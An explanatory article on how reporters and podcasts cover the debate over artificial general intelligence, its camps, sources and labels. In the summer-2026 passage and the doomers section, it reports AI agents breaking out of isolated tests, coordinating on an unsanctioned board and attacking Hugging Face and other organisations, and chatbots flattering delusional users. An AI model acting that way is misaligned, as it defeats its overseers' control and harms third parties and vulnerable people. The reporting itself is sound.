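# How journalists and podcasters report the debate over artificial general intelligence

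## The AGI debate and the journalism that covers it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and people who predict different arrival dates for AGI may have different systems in mind, so a reporter has to ask each source what they mean by it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Many who fear it expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explains as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically.

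Existential risk covers more than extinction. *Existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy the long-term potential of life. That includes human extinction, a collapse from which nobody recovers, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. General news tends to use only the narrower sense. In late September 2026, for example, the American network CBS titled a Sunday segment *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* The difference matters when a source gives a number, because an estimate of existential risk may include outcomes in which everybody lives.

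### What people disagree about

People disagree about whether AGI is near, whether it would be disastrous, and what anyone should do about it. Those who agree on one question may disagree on the others. Some expect AGI soon and welcome it, and accelerationists believe they have a moral duty to speed it up. Others expect it soon and want governments to forbid the next step. Sceptics doubt that AGI is near: some call the race a con, some think today's language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas, and some expect a powerful technology that institutions will adopt slowly.

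Other writers object to the terms of the argument. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, contends that framing the debate as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. A person can hold that view and still want strict regulation, but a reporter who asks only "how worried are you?" will place Lennard beside people who want no regulation at all.

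### From specialist concern to daily news

The podcast Hard Fork, which the New York Times produced from 2022 to September 2026, is a fair record of how the AGI debate reached a general audience. Casey Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, recalls that he and co-host Kevin Roose pitched it in 2021 as a programme about cryptocurrency and the blockchain. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the first episodes, and the hosts began regularly inviting AI executives and questioning them about safety. In February 2023 Roose published a long and disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Newton credits that conversation with bringing AI safety into the mainstream, and remembers that it also drew much ridicule.

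The first large wave of public warnings came in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, legislators drafted bills, and some of the field's best-known scientists toured the world talking about extinction. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both signed open letters of this kind. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) relays an objection from critics that would return three years later, that talk of extinction distracts from data theft and biased algorithms. It adds that Musk and Altman stood to gain if the public believed that only their products could save it.

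The introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, an interview published on 24 March 2026, describes a public that had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and had stopped discussing the end of the world. Only extinction faded as a topic, since Newton reports that Hard Fork's audience grew the more its hosts talked about AI. Longer work on the danger also continued. Nate Soares, the guest in that interview, had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and in the autumn of 2025 the podcast company Longview was releasing *The Last Invention*, a series on the history of AGI and the people who argue over it.

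Events in the summer of 2026 gave reporters something more concrete than forecasts to cover. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, disclosed that its models had left their closed test environments and compromised at least three outside organisations. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to pace the technology's development, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?*.

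The surge began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on the social platform X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the post to that Tuesday. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". By the next evening, when PBS News Hour led with the story, X had counted more than 70 million views. Two days after the post, the count was 159 million, though X counts how often a post appears on a screen, which doesn't show how many people read or believed it.

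Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed in his job. A reporter who gives both men the same label will find it hard to convey that they agreed about the danger but responded to it in opposite ways.

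Little of this was new to specialists. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because Anthropic employees had resigned over safety before. He discloses that his fiancé works at the company. He also cites Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post, who observed that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. Journalists who follow a field closely may be slow to notice when an old claim becomes news to everyone else.

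General news outlets picked up the story quickly. On 15 September, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Geoff Brumfiel (2026) said on NPR's All Things Considered that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged within a week. The next day Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, discussed whether a pause was possible in *The end of the world is AI?*, an episode of the daily podcast The Intelligence. WNYC, New York's public radio station, ran *AI Doomsday?* as an hour of its morning talk show, and on 18 September its media programme followed with *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. By the end of the month the story had reached family coverage. Brittany Shammas (2026) opened a CNN report, *Parents confront a new fear*, with a mother who stopped abruptly as she read the warnings on her phone while walking home from the school run.

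Fortune (2026) points to public anger about data centres to explain why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. When two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, pollsters barely tracked opposition to data centres, and much of the public saw the turmoil as an internal company matter. In February and March 2026, three pollsters found opinion turning against data centres, just as another researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned from Anthropic. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

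The timing fits, but people can worry about higher electricity bills without fearing extinction, and much else had changed since February. Newton gives more weight to the Hugging Face attack and the general turn in opinion against AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also published a warning shortly before Coxon's post. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily halt advanced AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each one mattered.

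Complaints about the coverage quickly followed. Emily Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, objected that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. In the Irish Times, Hugh Linehan (2026) made a similar complaint about the press in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* The criticism is fair for much of the first week's reporting, but less so for The Economist and WNYC, whose programmes directly discussed a pause and government action.

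Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, went further and accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about more capable systems still to come, and METR's findings were about what agents did, so any outlet that reported awareness had gone beyond that evidence. Bode also charged that the industry had talked journalists into the story for its own purposes. This is harder to settle, because Hubinger's employer was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while Coxon had just quit and was attacking both of his former employers.

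### Four kinds of work

Listeners who want more than the daily news can turn to four kinds of work, which differ in what a reporter can do and what a reporter is likely to miss.

In a reported narrative series, producers record many people over months and a narrator arranges the recordings into a story. In *The Last Invention*, the main example here, the episode of 13 November 2025 presented people who want the benefits of AGI and are looking for a safe way to get them. The episode of 20 November presented accelerationists, with five guests in 54 minutes. Unlike a news item, this form has room for history, and it lets listeners hear one position at length before they hear an opposing one. Patient searching can also turn up sources that nobody else has. Longview's producers found and interviewed a young man whom prosecutors later charged with trying to kill Altman.

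The same method also has drawbacks. The narrator decides who speaks after whom, and the audience cannot hear what the editors cut. A story also needs rivals and stakes, which favours guests who predict paradise or ruin over those who expect slow adoption. Finished episodes also go out of date. Longview released its programme on the sceptics on 20 February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, so anyone who plays it now does not hear the sceptics' response to the event that most changed the argument.

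Interview shows are quicker to make, and they let listeners judge a guest's answers for themselves. Hard Fork was one. Another is *Dream Machines*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. Its hosts, a journalist and a novelist, set out to avoid both industry hype and gloom, and have talked with guests about music, scientific research and who will profit from AI. Longview also used the interview format on 19 December 2025, when it gave the columnist Ezra Klein about an hour, longer than the five accelerationists had shared. The format depends heavily on the host, because a fluent guest can make a false claim and move on before anyone has checked it. Newton writes that he is still haunted by the thought that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might have come on Hard Fork and "beguiled us" if the show had started a little earlier.

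During the September surge, many interviewers chose other journalists as guests. PBS News Hour spoke to a Wall Street Journal reporter. WNYC's morning show interviewed writers from The Atlantic and Vox, and its media programme interviewed Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker. Such guests are easy to book at short notice and are used to explaining things. But the audience hears a researcher's claim at second hand, and the interviewer cannot press the person who made it.

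Magazine features give a writer time to read documents, return to sources and describe people who would never agree to be recorded. Billy Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), published in TIME a week after Coxon's post, covered the alarm inside the industry and the struggle to turn warnings into action. Rothman's "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?" in The New Yorker is another feature from the same period. Readers need to distinguish these features from the opinion essays that magazines also print. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, while Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued in Prospect that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. Both essays state their conclusions openly, whereas a feature writer's judgement is harder to see because it lies in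 the choice of whom to follow and which scene to open with.

In the fourth kind of show, the host belongs to one of the camps, and may also be a journalist. Adam Becker, a journalist and astrophysicist, hosts Dreaming Against The Machine, whose stated aim is to "take back the terms of the public conversation" from technology oligarchs. Its episode *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* was released on 22 September 2026. Steve Bannon's War Room criticises the companies from the populist right, and Ed Zitron, a sceptic, has his own podcast. Such hosts can develop an argument over many episodes without stopping to justify its premises, so their shows are useful for learning how members of a camp reason among themselves. They are a poor guide to whether the camp is right, because a host who agrees with a guest has little reason to challenge them.

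The kinds overlap, and people move between them. Bannon and Zitron have both been guests on *The Last Invention*, so a reporter may be interviewing someone who makes the same argument to an audience every week. The wider dispute over guests also continues. On 2 November, Émile Torres (2026) complained in *The Media Is Failing Us* that major outlets keep featuring members of one futurist movement, and cited a New York Times podcast of 1 October with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

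Reporters in any format make much the same decisions in roughly the same order. They decide how to divide the debate, whom to ask to speak for each part, how to test what those people say, how much room to give them, and which financial and personal ties to disclose. If a source begins to talk of violence, the reporter must also decide whether to warn someone. After a threat or an attack, the reporter must decide what to publish.

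## Dividing the debate into camps

Reporters can sort people in the AGI debate by what they expect the technology to do, how much they fear it, what they want governments to do, or party politics. Each method may group the same person with different people, so the choice of method affects who seems to agree with whom.

Longview's series *The Last Invention* gave whole episodes to camps in the AGI debate. The doomers came first, on 6 November 2025, followed by the scouts and the accelerationists. Steve Bannon made the case for the populist right in January 2026, shortly before the episode on the sceptics. Longview's series on street homelessness also divides its subject into camps, with one wanting more resources and another wanting more rule of law.

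### The camps of *The Last Invention*

"Doomer" is a common and often resented word for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone or end human control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, make that case in Longview's *The AI Doomers* (2025).

Their argument starts from how companies make AI models. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but training produces a model made of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it behaves as it does. Soares describes models as "grown, not crafted". He gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Its developers wanted to make it less "woke", but they could not control how its behaviour changed, and soon afterwards, with a little goading from users, it was calling itself MechaHitler.

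Soares draws a second lesson from people who became psychotic during long conversations with ChatGPT, which is that a model can describe the right way to behave and still behave otherwise. If someone asks ChatGPT directly how to treat a person with signs of mania and a new theory of physics, it says the person should get some sleep. In some of the actual conversations, it told such people that they were the chosen one.

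The argument extends to superintelligence by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but once they had technology they invented birth control and junk food. Training a model to be helpful may likewise leave it with preferences that only happen to produce helpful behaviour today. A much more capable system would then reshape the world to suit those preferences. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), Soares adds that humanity would not get a second try.

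Soares and Leahy want governments to ban the race to superintelligence by treaty. Soares would still allow self-driving cars, medical research and today's ChatGPT. Leahy compares building superintelligence to making explosives in the backyard, which is illegal because it could kill the neighbours too. He thinks American companies would obey such a law immediately. He treats China as a disarmament problem, hard in the same way as nuclear talks with the Soviet Union.

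The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the first part of this argument better than Grok did, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, which their developers had not intended. The last step, from systems nobody fully controls to everyone's death, still rests on reasoning and analogy.

"Scout" is the programme's own term. Longview's *The Scouts* (2025) traces the camp to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had noticed that people who worried about AI and people who built it rarely met, and that each side thought the other crazy or reckless. He invited both groups to the conference. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had just come out, went because safety ideas are of little use unless the people building AI adopt them. Musk promised $10 million for safety research, and many of those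 present later signed principles that included a promise to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Tegmark now finds some of these principles depressing to reread because competition has eroded them.

The two scouts who argue the case at length are Liv Boeree, a poker champion and game theorist, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that seeks ways to do the most good. MacAskill fears engineered pandemics, loss of control to AI, and one country dominating the world and then falling under a dictator. But he does not think catastrophe is inevitable, and he expects large benefits. For example, human negotiators can conduct only so much diplomacy between the United States and China, and AI diplomats might find many more agreements that suit both countries. Boeree believes the present course leads to a "lose-lose" outcome and wants everyone,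 including onlookers, to help find the narrow path to a better one.

The scouts share a hope and a sense of urgency, but not a specific policy. Someone who wants the benefits of AGI and is looking for a safe route to them could support more safety research, a treaty or a long pause, so a listener cannot tell from the name alone what a scout would forbid.

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, but their reasons differ widely. Longview's *The Accelerationists* (2025) centres on two accelerationists. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the hardware company Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos", started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as an answer to effective altruism. He argues that pessimism is self-fulfilling because frightened people hand power to central institutions that promise safety, and those institutions' rules make housing, medicine and education more expensive. He accepts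 that some money should go to AI safety research, but he trusts markets more than top-down rules to keep AI useful. He expects people to end up with only a few controls over AI, much as a central bank can set the interest rate without controlling the economy.

Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, argues more carefully that AI should be judged by its effect on the total risk humanity faces, which already includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. If AI helps prevent these, the total may fall even though AI adds its own danger. He also doubts that anyone can arrange a general halt, since people have not agreed on climate change, where the physics is simpler. He thinks a plea to slow down will persuade only those who already care and leave the careless ahead.

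Hoffman's calculation depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the other dangers together carried a 5% risk of ending humanity, even an AI that removed all of them would lower the total risk only if it added less than five percentage points itself. Hoffman believes AI adds little, and he rejected as "completely incorrect" the 60% chance of extinction that he attributed to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Soares starts from much higher figures. He compares the situation to a nearly finished bridge whose engineers disagree over whether the chance of collapse is 2% or 25%, and says that nobody would let people drive across it.

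The producers place several other groups around Hoffman and Verdon. The investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen want faster technological progress, and Andreessen regards the forces opposing it as anti-human. Alex Williams of the University of East Anglia is a socialist who wants machines to take over dangerous and meaningless jobs. The producers also include the heads of the big laboratories, who share the doomers' fear but think the safest course is to build AGI before someone less careful does. Two more guests, Olivier Oullier and Guido de Croon, demonstrate a headset that reads brain signals and an insect-sized drone for greenhouses. They describe useful technology that Soares might also welcome, but a listener could easily take them for members of a movement.

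Bannon appeared with Joe Allen, his show's technology editor. Longview summarised their aims as breaking up the big technology companies, forcing the laboratories to disclose more and blocking any federal measure that would override state AI laws. Bannon described AI as a turning point for the species, driven by an elite that he accuses of "techno-feudalism". In his account, the public pays for the laboratories and loses jobs, bargaining power and eventually its autonomy. He is mainly concerned with who holds power, and on that point he is closer to Natasha Lennard, who also objects to executives growing rich from the race, than to Verdon, whose ideas President Trump and Vice-President Vance have partly adopted.

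The producers put the sceptics last and divided them into three groups. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter, represents the view that AI is a grift. In Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he argues that the two companies use subscription prices to hide the true cost of their products. Shortform's *The Man Who Calls BS on AI* (2026) summarises his claims that Amazon, Google and Microsoft fund laboratories that spend the money on those companies' services, and that OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in a year.

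Such losses are relevant to whether the companies can survive, but they are weak evidence of what the models can do. In *Episode 72* of Things I Know Nothing About, Zitron said that AI was already "at the limits". That claim looks weaker in light of later reporting. By October 2026, Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, were describing software that solved decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon.

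Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, speaks for those who think language models are the wrong path to AGI, no matter how large they are. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he argued that the field was quietly giving up on size alone and adding other methods to compensate. This makes his view hard to test from outside. If a laboratory reached AGI by combining language models with something else, Marcus could fairly say he had been right about language models, though people would still have to deal with AGI.

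Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Sayash Kapoor, speaks for those who expect AI to be adopted slowly. A record score on a mathematics test is weak evidence against this view. Figures on how fast hospitals, courts and firms change their work would be a far better test of it.

Grouping the three under one heading hurts the more careful among them. The host of Things I Know Nothing About, who found Marcus and Narayanan thoughtful, complained that bad scepticism makes it easier for AI companies to dismiss all criticism as unserious.

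### People who belong in more than one camp

Several of the programme's guests would fit in another camp. Longview classes Tegmark as a scout, but his Future of Life Institute is the largest single funder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The institute also published the 2023 open letter that inspired PauseAI's name. Longview classes MacAskill as a scout too, while Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* ties him and his movement to "AI doomerism". Verdon similarly told Longview that effective altruism had mutated into the doomer camp.

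People also change camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, spent the early 2000s telling technology companies that no human endeavour mattered more than building AI. Leahy says he was an accelerationist between about 16 and 19, and compares this to an emo phase. Soares still calls himself a techno-optimist who favours nuclear energy and supersonic passenger jets but makes an exception for superintelligence. A reporter who presents doomers as hostile to technology misrepresents him and misses the most interesting question to ask him, which is what makes this technology different.

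A division into camps can also lose a camp when another outlet covers the debate. When Andy Mills of Longview visited another podcast in December 2025, Saul (2025), in *The AI Debate*, presented the episode as "Accelerationists vs. Doomers". The title left out the scouts, whose own episode had come out within the previous month. A two-sided contest makes a better headline, but it leaves out people who both want and fear AGI.

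### Other ways to divide the debate

Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the former hosts of Hard Fork, divided the debate differently when they launched the podcast Machine Gods with NPR in October 2026. They see the conversation as veering between sceptics and accelerationists. Sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender believe that language models have flaws that rule out anything like superintelligence. The accelerationists are above all the wing of the Republican Party around the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In their view, hundreds of millions of ordinary people fall between these two groups and are trying to understand what the week's news means for them. The hosts aim to serve those people with what they call "AI realism".

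Newsroom America's *NPR launching new AI podcast 'Machine Gods'* (2026) reports the short definition as taking the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed. Newton and Roose promise "considered uncertainty" and hold that no outcome is inevitable. They resist being "doomer journalists" because many people already feel that AI is taking power away from them, and coverage that offers only panic can leave both those people and the hosts feeling hopeless.

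Newton and Roose leave doomers out of their two poles. They have not ignored this group. They say the people issuing warnings have been right about many things for a long time, and their second episode was an interview with two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They also explain that self-interest may shape each pole, since an academic who has spent a career on other methods may want language models to fail, and an investor may want no rules. But because doomers are in neither pole, the hosts do not examine their motives in the same way, although some doomers also have books to sell or organisations to fund.

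Any reporter who names two extremes and stands between them looks reasonable. The middle would be different under the Longview producers' three original camps, where the scouts fall between the doomers and the accelerationists. Neither arrangement is evidence that the truth lies in the middle. If Soares is right about the danger, for example, the sensible position is near one end of Longview's range.

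Some critics instead put doomers, scouts and accelerationists in one camp. Molly White (2023), in *Effective obfuscation*, argued that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume a hugely powerful AGI will arrive soon. In her view, that assumption leaves little room to discuss poorly paid data workers, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. Émile Torres similarly criticizes outlets that keep featuring one futurist movement.

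Longview's own reporting gives this some historical support. In the 1990s Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, all took part in an email list run by the Extropians, futurists who hoped technology would overcome death. This common origin explains why they share a vocabulary and know one another. It doesn't show that they are wrong about AGI, and since 2023 many scientists, politicians and members of the public who were never on that list have come to similar worries. White's division is most useful for showing reporters that they should add people who study or suffer AI's current harms, who have no camp of their own in *The Last Invention*.

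### Lawful campaigns, civil disobedience and violence

Relying on camps based on belief becomes dangerous when somebody commits a crime. Many people think that humanity will die unless someone stops AGI, but they differ in what they are willing to do. They include an author who lobbies for a treaty, a campaigner who blocks a door and a very small number who favour violence.

After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, attention turned to two groups with similar names. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) sets out how they differ. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what it regards as dangerous frontier AI. The group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has many local chapters. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Elmore was on the way to Washington for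 a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the attack.

Stop AI seeks a permanent ban and uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Sam Kirchner, who later disappeared, and Guido Reichstadter launched it in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. Elmore says she threw them out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 officers booked him into jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI removed both founders during 2025 and says its present leaders are committed to nonviolence. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

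Both groups condemned the attack and said the accused man had never been a member, but he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, and joined Stop AI's public forum. Reporters who call him "a PauseAI activist" treat posting on an open forum as membership. The label may also link him to PauseAI US, which organises through other channels, and it can make lawful campaigners look like suspects while they are trying to meet legislators.

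Some people think the separation is too simple. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He added that ignoring people's concerns can also cause resentment.

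Both claims can be true, because an organisation can sincerely reject violence while its predictions influence someone who does not. To report such an influence, a journalist needs evidence of what the accused read, when he read it and how he understood it. A shared belief or an account on the same server is not enough. Weiss-Blatt's warning describes a real possibility, but it does not establish that either group caused this attack.

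### Who accepts the labels

Verdon embraces the word "accelerationist", but Hoffman dislikes it, even though he too wants the AI future to come quickly. Longview's narrator tells listeners this in one sentence before the interview begins, which lets them judge the label for themselves.

The word has an older history that Hoffman might want to avoid. In Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, the hosts of a University of Chicago podcast discuss the philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s wanted to speed up technology and capitalism to bring about radical change, and who rejected liberal democracy. Williams's socialist version has quite different aims. A reporter who calls all of these people accelerationists without further explanation leaves out why each of them wants to speed things up.

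People usually apply the word "doomer" to others rather than to themselves. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, introduced Soares as one of the world's leading AI doomers, apparently as a plain description. In other settings the word is an insult. Techdirt describes how accelerationists dismiss those who question them as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists, and Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents e/acc as a counterforce to "doomer movements". Newton and Roose apply the word lightly to themselves when they admit to "doomer moments". Because "doomer" can be a neutral category, a joke or an attack, "thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone" is safer in a news report, though longer.

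The friendlier labels cause arguments too. Newton and Roose call their own approach realism and put Marcus at the sceptical extreme, but Marcus also claims to be an AI "realist", according to Keen On America, Andrew Keen's interview podcast. Almost everyone in the debate believes they are being realistic. "Scout" suggests someone sensible who goes ahead to find the way, so the producers complimented one camp by giving it that name. It would be fairer to describe all the camps by what their members want.

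### An example with three questions

A reporter can sort people more finely by asking each of them three yes-or-no questions. Will AGI come soon? Will it be disastrous on the present course? Should governments slow it down? There are eight possible combinations of answers.

The answers are meaningful only if the terms are defined. In this example, "soon" means within 20 years, and "disastrous" means at least a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone or ends human control. The table shows the eight combinations of answers and places three people by what they had said, or reportedly said, by November 2025.

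| AGI soon? | Disastrous on the present course? | Should governments slow it? | Who might answer this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Connor Leahy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic |
| Yes | No | Yes | A union official who expects safe AI but wants workers to have time to adjust |
| Yes | No | No | Reid Hoffman |
| No | Yes | Yes | A lawmaker who thinks the danger is distant and wants rules ready early |
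| No | Yes | No | A researcher who thinks the danger is distant and any rules premature |
| No | No | Yes | A resident who wants to stop data centres because of electricity bills |
| No | No | No | An economist who sees an ordinary product and trusts the market |

Leahy is easy to place in a camp because he wants the law to forbid superintelligence and now expects AGI much sooner than 2040 or 2050, his earlier estimate. Hoffman gave Longview no simple date for AGI, but he spoke of people looking back on this period in 10 or 20 years as a turning point in history. He thinks AI will lower the total risk to humanity and that telling everyone to stop does not work.

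Amodei is harder to place. Soares reports that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going really badly but justifies building AGI anyway on the grounds that Anthropic may do it better than the next company. Tegmark adds that Amodei wants the United States to build it before China does. Both men are critics, so a reporter should check Amodei's own words before attributing a position to him. His camp also depends heavily on the probability threshold chosen for "disastrous". If the threshold were "more likely than not", his 25% would count as a no, and he would join Hoffman, who thinks the alarm is excessive. Evan Hubinger, who estimates more than 10%, could move in the same way.

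Three more people do not fit into a single row. Boeree, like Leahy, believes the present course is disastrous, although the producers put the two in separate camps. She asks builders and the public to find a better path together, which could mean a government slowdown or something else. Bannon expects a turning point for the species and a loss of human autonomy, but he asks governments to break up companies and force disclosure, which might slow AI without being designed to. Zitron calls the claims for AI a con and so answers no to the first question. On the second, he would deny that superintelligence will kill anyone, but he thinks the industry could easily collapse, which could be a disaster of another kind.

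The third question causes most of the confusion, because "slow it" can mean a treaty, a pause, a break-up of companies or a local ban on data centres. Asking what a person wants a government to do, and to whom, would show more clearly where both Boeree and Bannon stand than any question about fear.

Answers also need dates, because positions change. In November 2025, Soares was urging the laboratory heads to beg the world to stop everyone, including them. In 2026, Platformer, the newsletter Newton founded, described the AI industry as "begging for a slowdown". A laboratory head who joined that appeal would now give the same three answers as Leahy while still building the systems Leahy wants to outlaw.

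## Finding people to speak for each camp

After sorting out the positions in the AGI debate, a reporter still needs to find people who hold them and will say so on a recording. Some sources write in with a tip. Reporters find others at conferences and meetings, at companies whose press offices invite them in, or on forums where people post under invented names. Each route reaches some kinds of people more easily than others.

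### A tip about a coup

*The Last Invention* began with a tip. In spring 2025, Mike Brock, a former technology executive, contacted the reporter Andy Mills on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Brock believed someone was tapping his phone, so Mills met him in person in California. Mills tells the story in the first episode of the series, *Ready or Not* (2025).

Brock alleged that a faction in Silicon Valley was plotting to take over the US government. He said that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office under Elon Musk, would first fire civil servants and replace them with AI, which would eventually make all the country's important decisions. He claimed the plot went as high as Vice-President Vance. He also believed private investigators had followed him after he published some of these accusations, and said he had briefed members of Congress, including Maxine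 Waters.

According to *Mike Brock's Techdirt Profile*, Brock had been on the leadership team at Block, a payments company. His essay *How Silicon Valley's Corrupted Libertarianism Is Dismantling American Democracy* describes a coup "executed not with guns but with backend migrations and database wipes". Much of the essay is a history of ideas, covering a 2001 book by the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe that recommended monarchy over democracy, the blogger Curtis Yarvin's attacks on democratic government, and a 2009 essay in which Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer thought freedom and democracy compatible. Anyone can check these texts, and they are good evidence that some influential people in technology have doubted democracy, but they don't show that anyone organised a plot.

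Mills started making calls. Waters did not respond to his interview request, which neither confirmed nor refuted Brock's account of the briefing. Mills says other claims "started to somewhat fall apart". Musk then left the administration, DOGE faltered, and for a while the tip seemed to lead nowhere.

As Mills talked to people close to AI, he concluded that a group of powerful technologists did want AI to replace almost everyone with a job, not only government workers. They were saying so publicly in interviews, and many of them thought it might be the best thing ever to happen to humanity. Mills therefore kept Brock's claim about what the technologists wanted, but dropped the claim that they were conspiring in secret. His version was much easier to support because he could play recordings of them.

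The producers still opened the series with Brock. The narrator, Gregory Warner, gives fair warning by calling the story a conspiracy theory in his first sentence, but listeners may remember the alleged coup better than the warning. Brock called the alleged plotters "the accelerationists", so listeners first heard the name from a man accusing the group of a coup. Accelerationists made their own case in an episode seven weeks later.

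Gillespie recalls in *Andy Mills on Quitting The New York Times* that Mills had helped create *Caliphate*, a New York Times podcast that won awards before it became clear that one of its main sources was not trustworthy. People who send tips have usually decided what the story is before they choose a reporter. A reporter can guard against this by listing each allegation and what would confirm it before the first interview. In Brock's case, a meeting with Waters, a surveillance operation and a plan for the federal government would each have needed different evidence.

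### Going where people gather

Reporters who do fieldwork have more choice over whom to meet, though they often depend on a guide. Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* about the rationalists, a community devoted to clearer reasoning, many of whose members worry about superintelligence. He gained access by showing that he understood their concerns. Around 2014, when much of the press was comparing the argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to the Terminator films, Chivers reviewed the book for the Telegraph, and some rationalists emailed him. Two years later he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for an article about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a literary agent suggested a book.

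Even then, Chivers had limited access. Yudkowsky was wary of him, and so was Scott Alexander, a popular blogger known for being exceptionally nice. Chivers went to meetings, where a rationalist named Paul Crowley looked after him, but he thinks he stayed on the fringe. He says many rationalists say whatever seems true to them without thinking about how it will sound. They have suffered for this and expect journalists to make it worse, which he thought was a sensible suspicion.

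Chivers came to admire some of the people he met. When he disagrees with Crowley or Anna Salamon, another rationalist, his first thought is that he is probably wrong. Such respect helps a writer explain a group's reasoning but can make them slower to challenge it. Chivers still kept some distance from the group's conclusions. He thought it good that some people worked on existential risk, but he gave his own money to malaria and deworming charities because he doubted that a small donation would make a difference to AI research.

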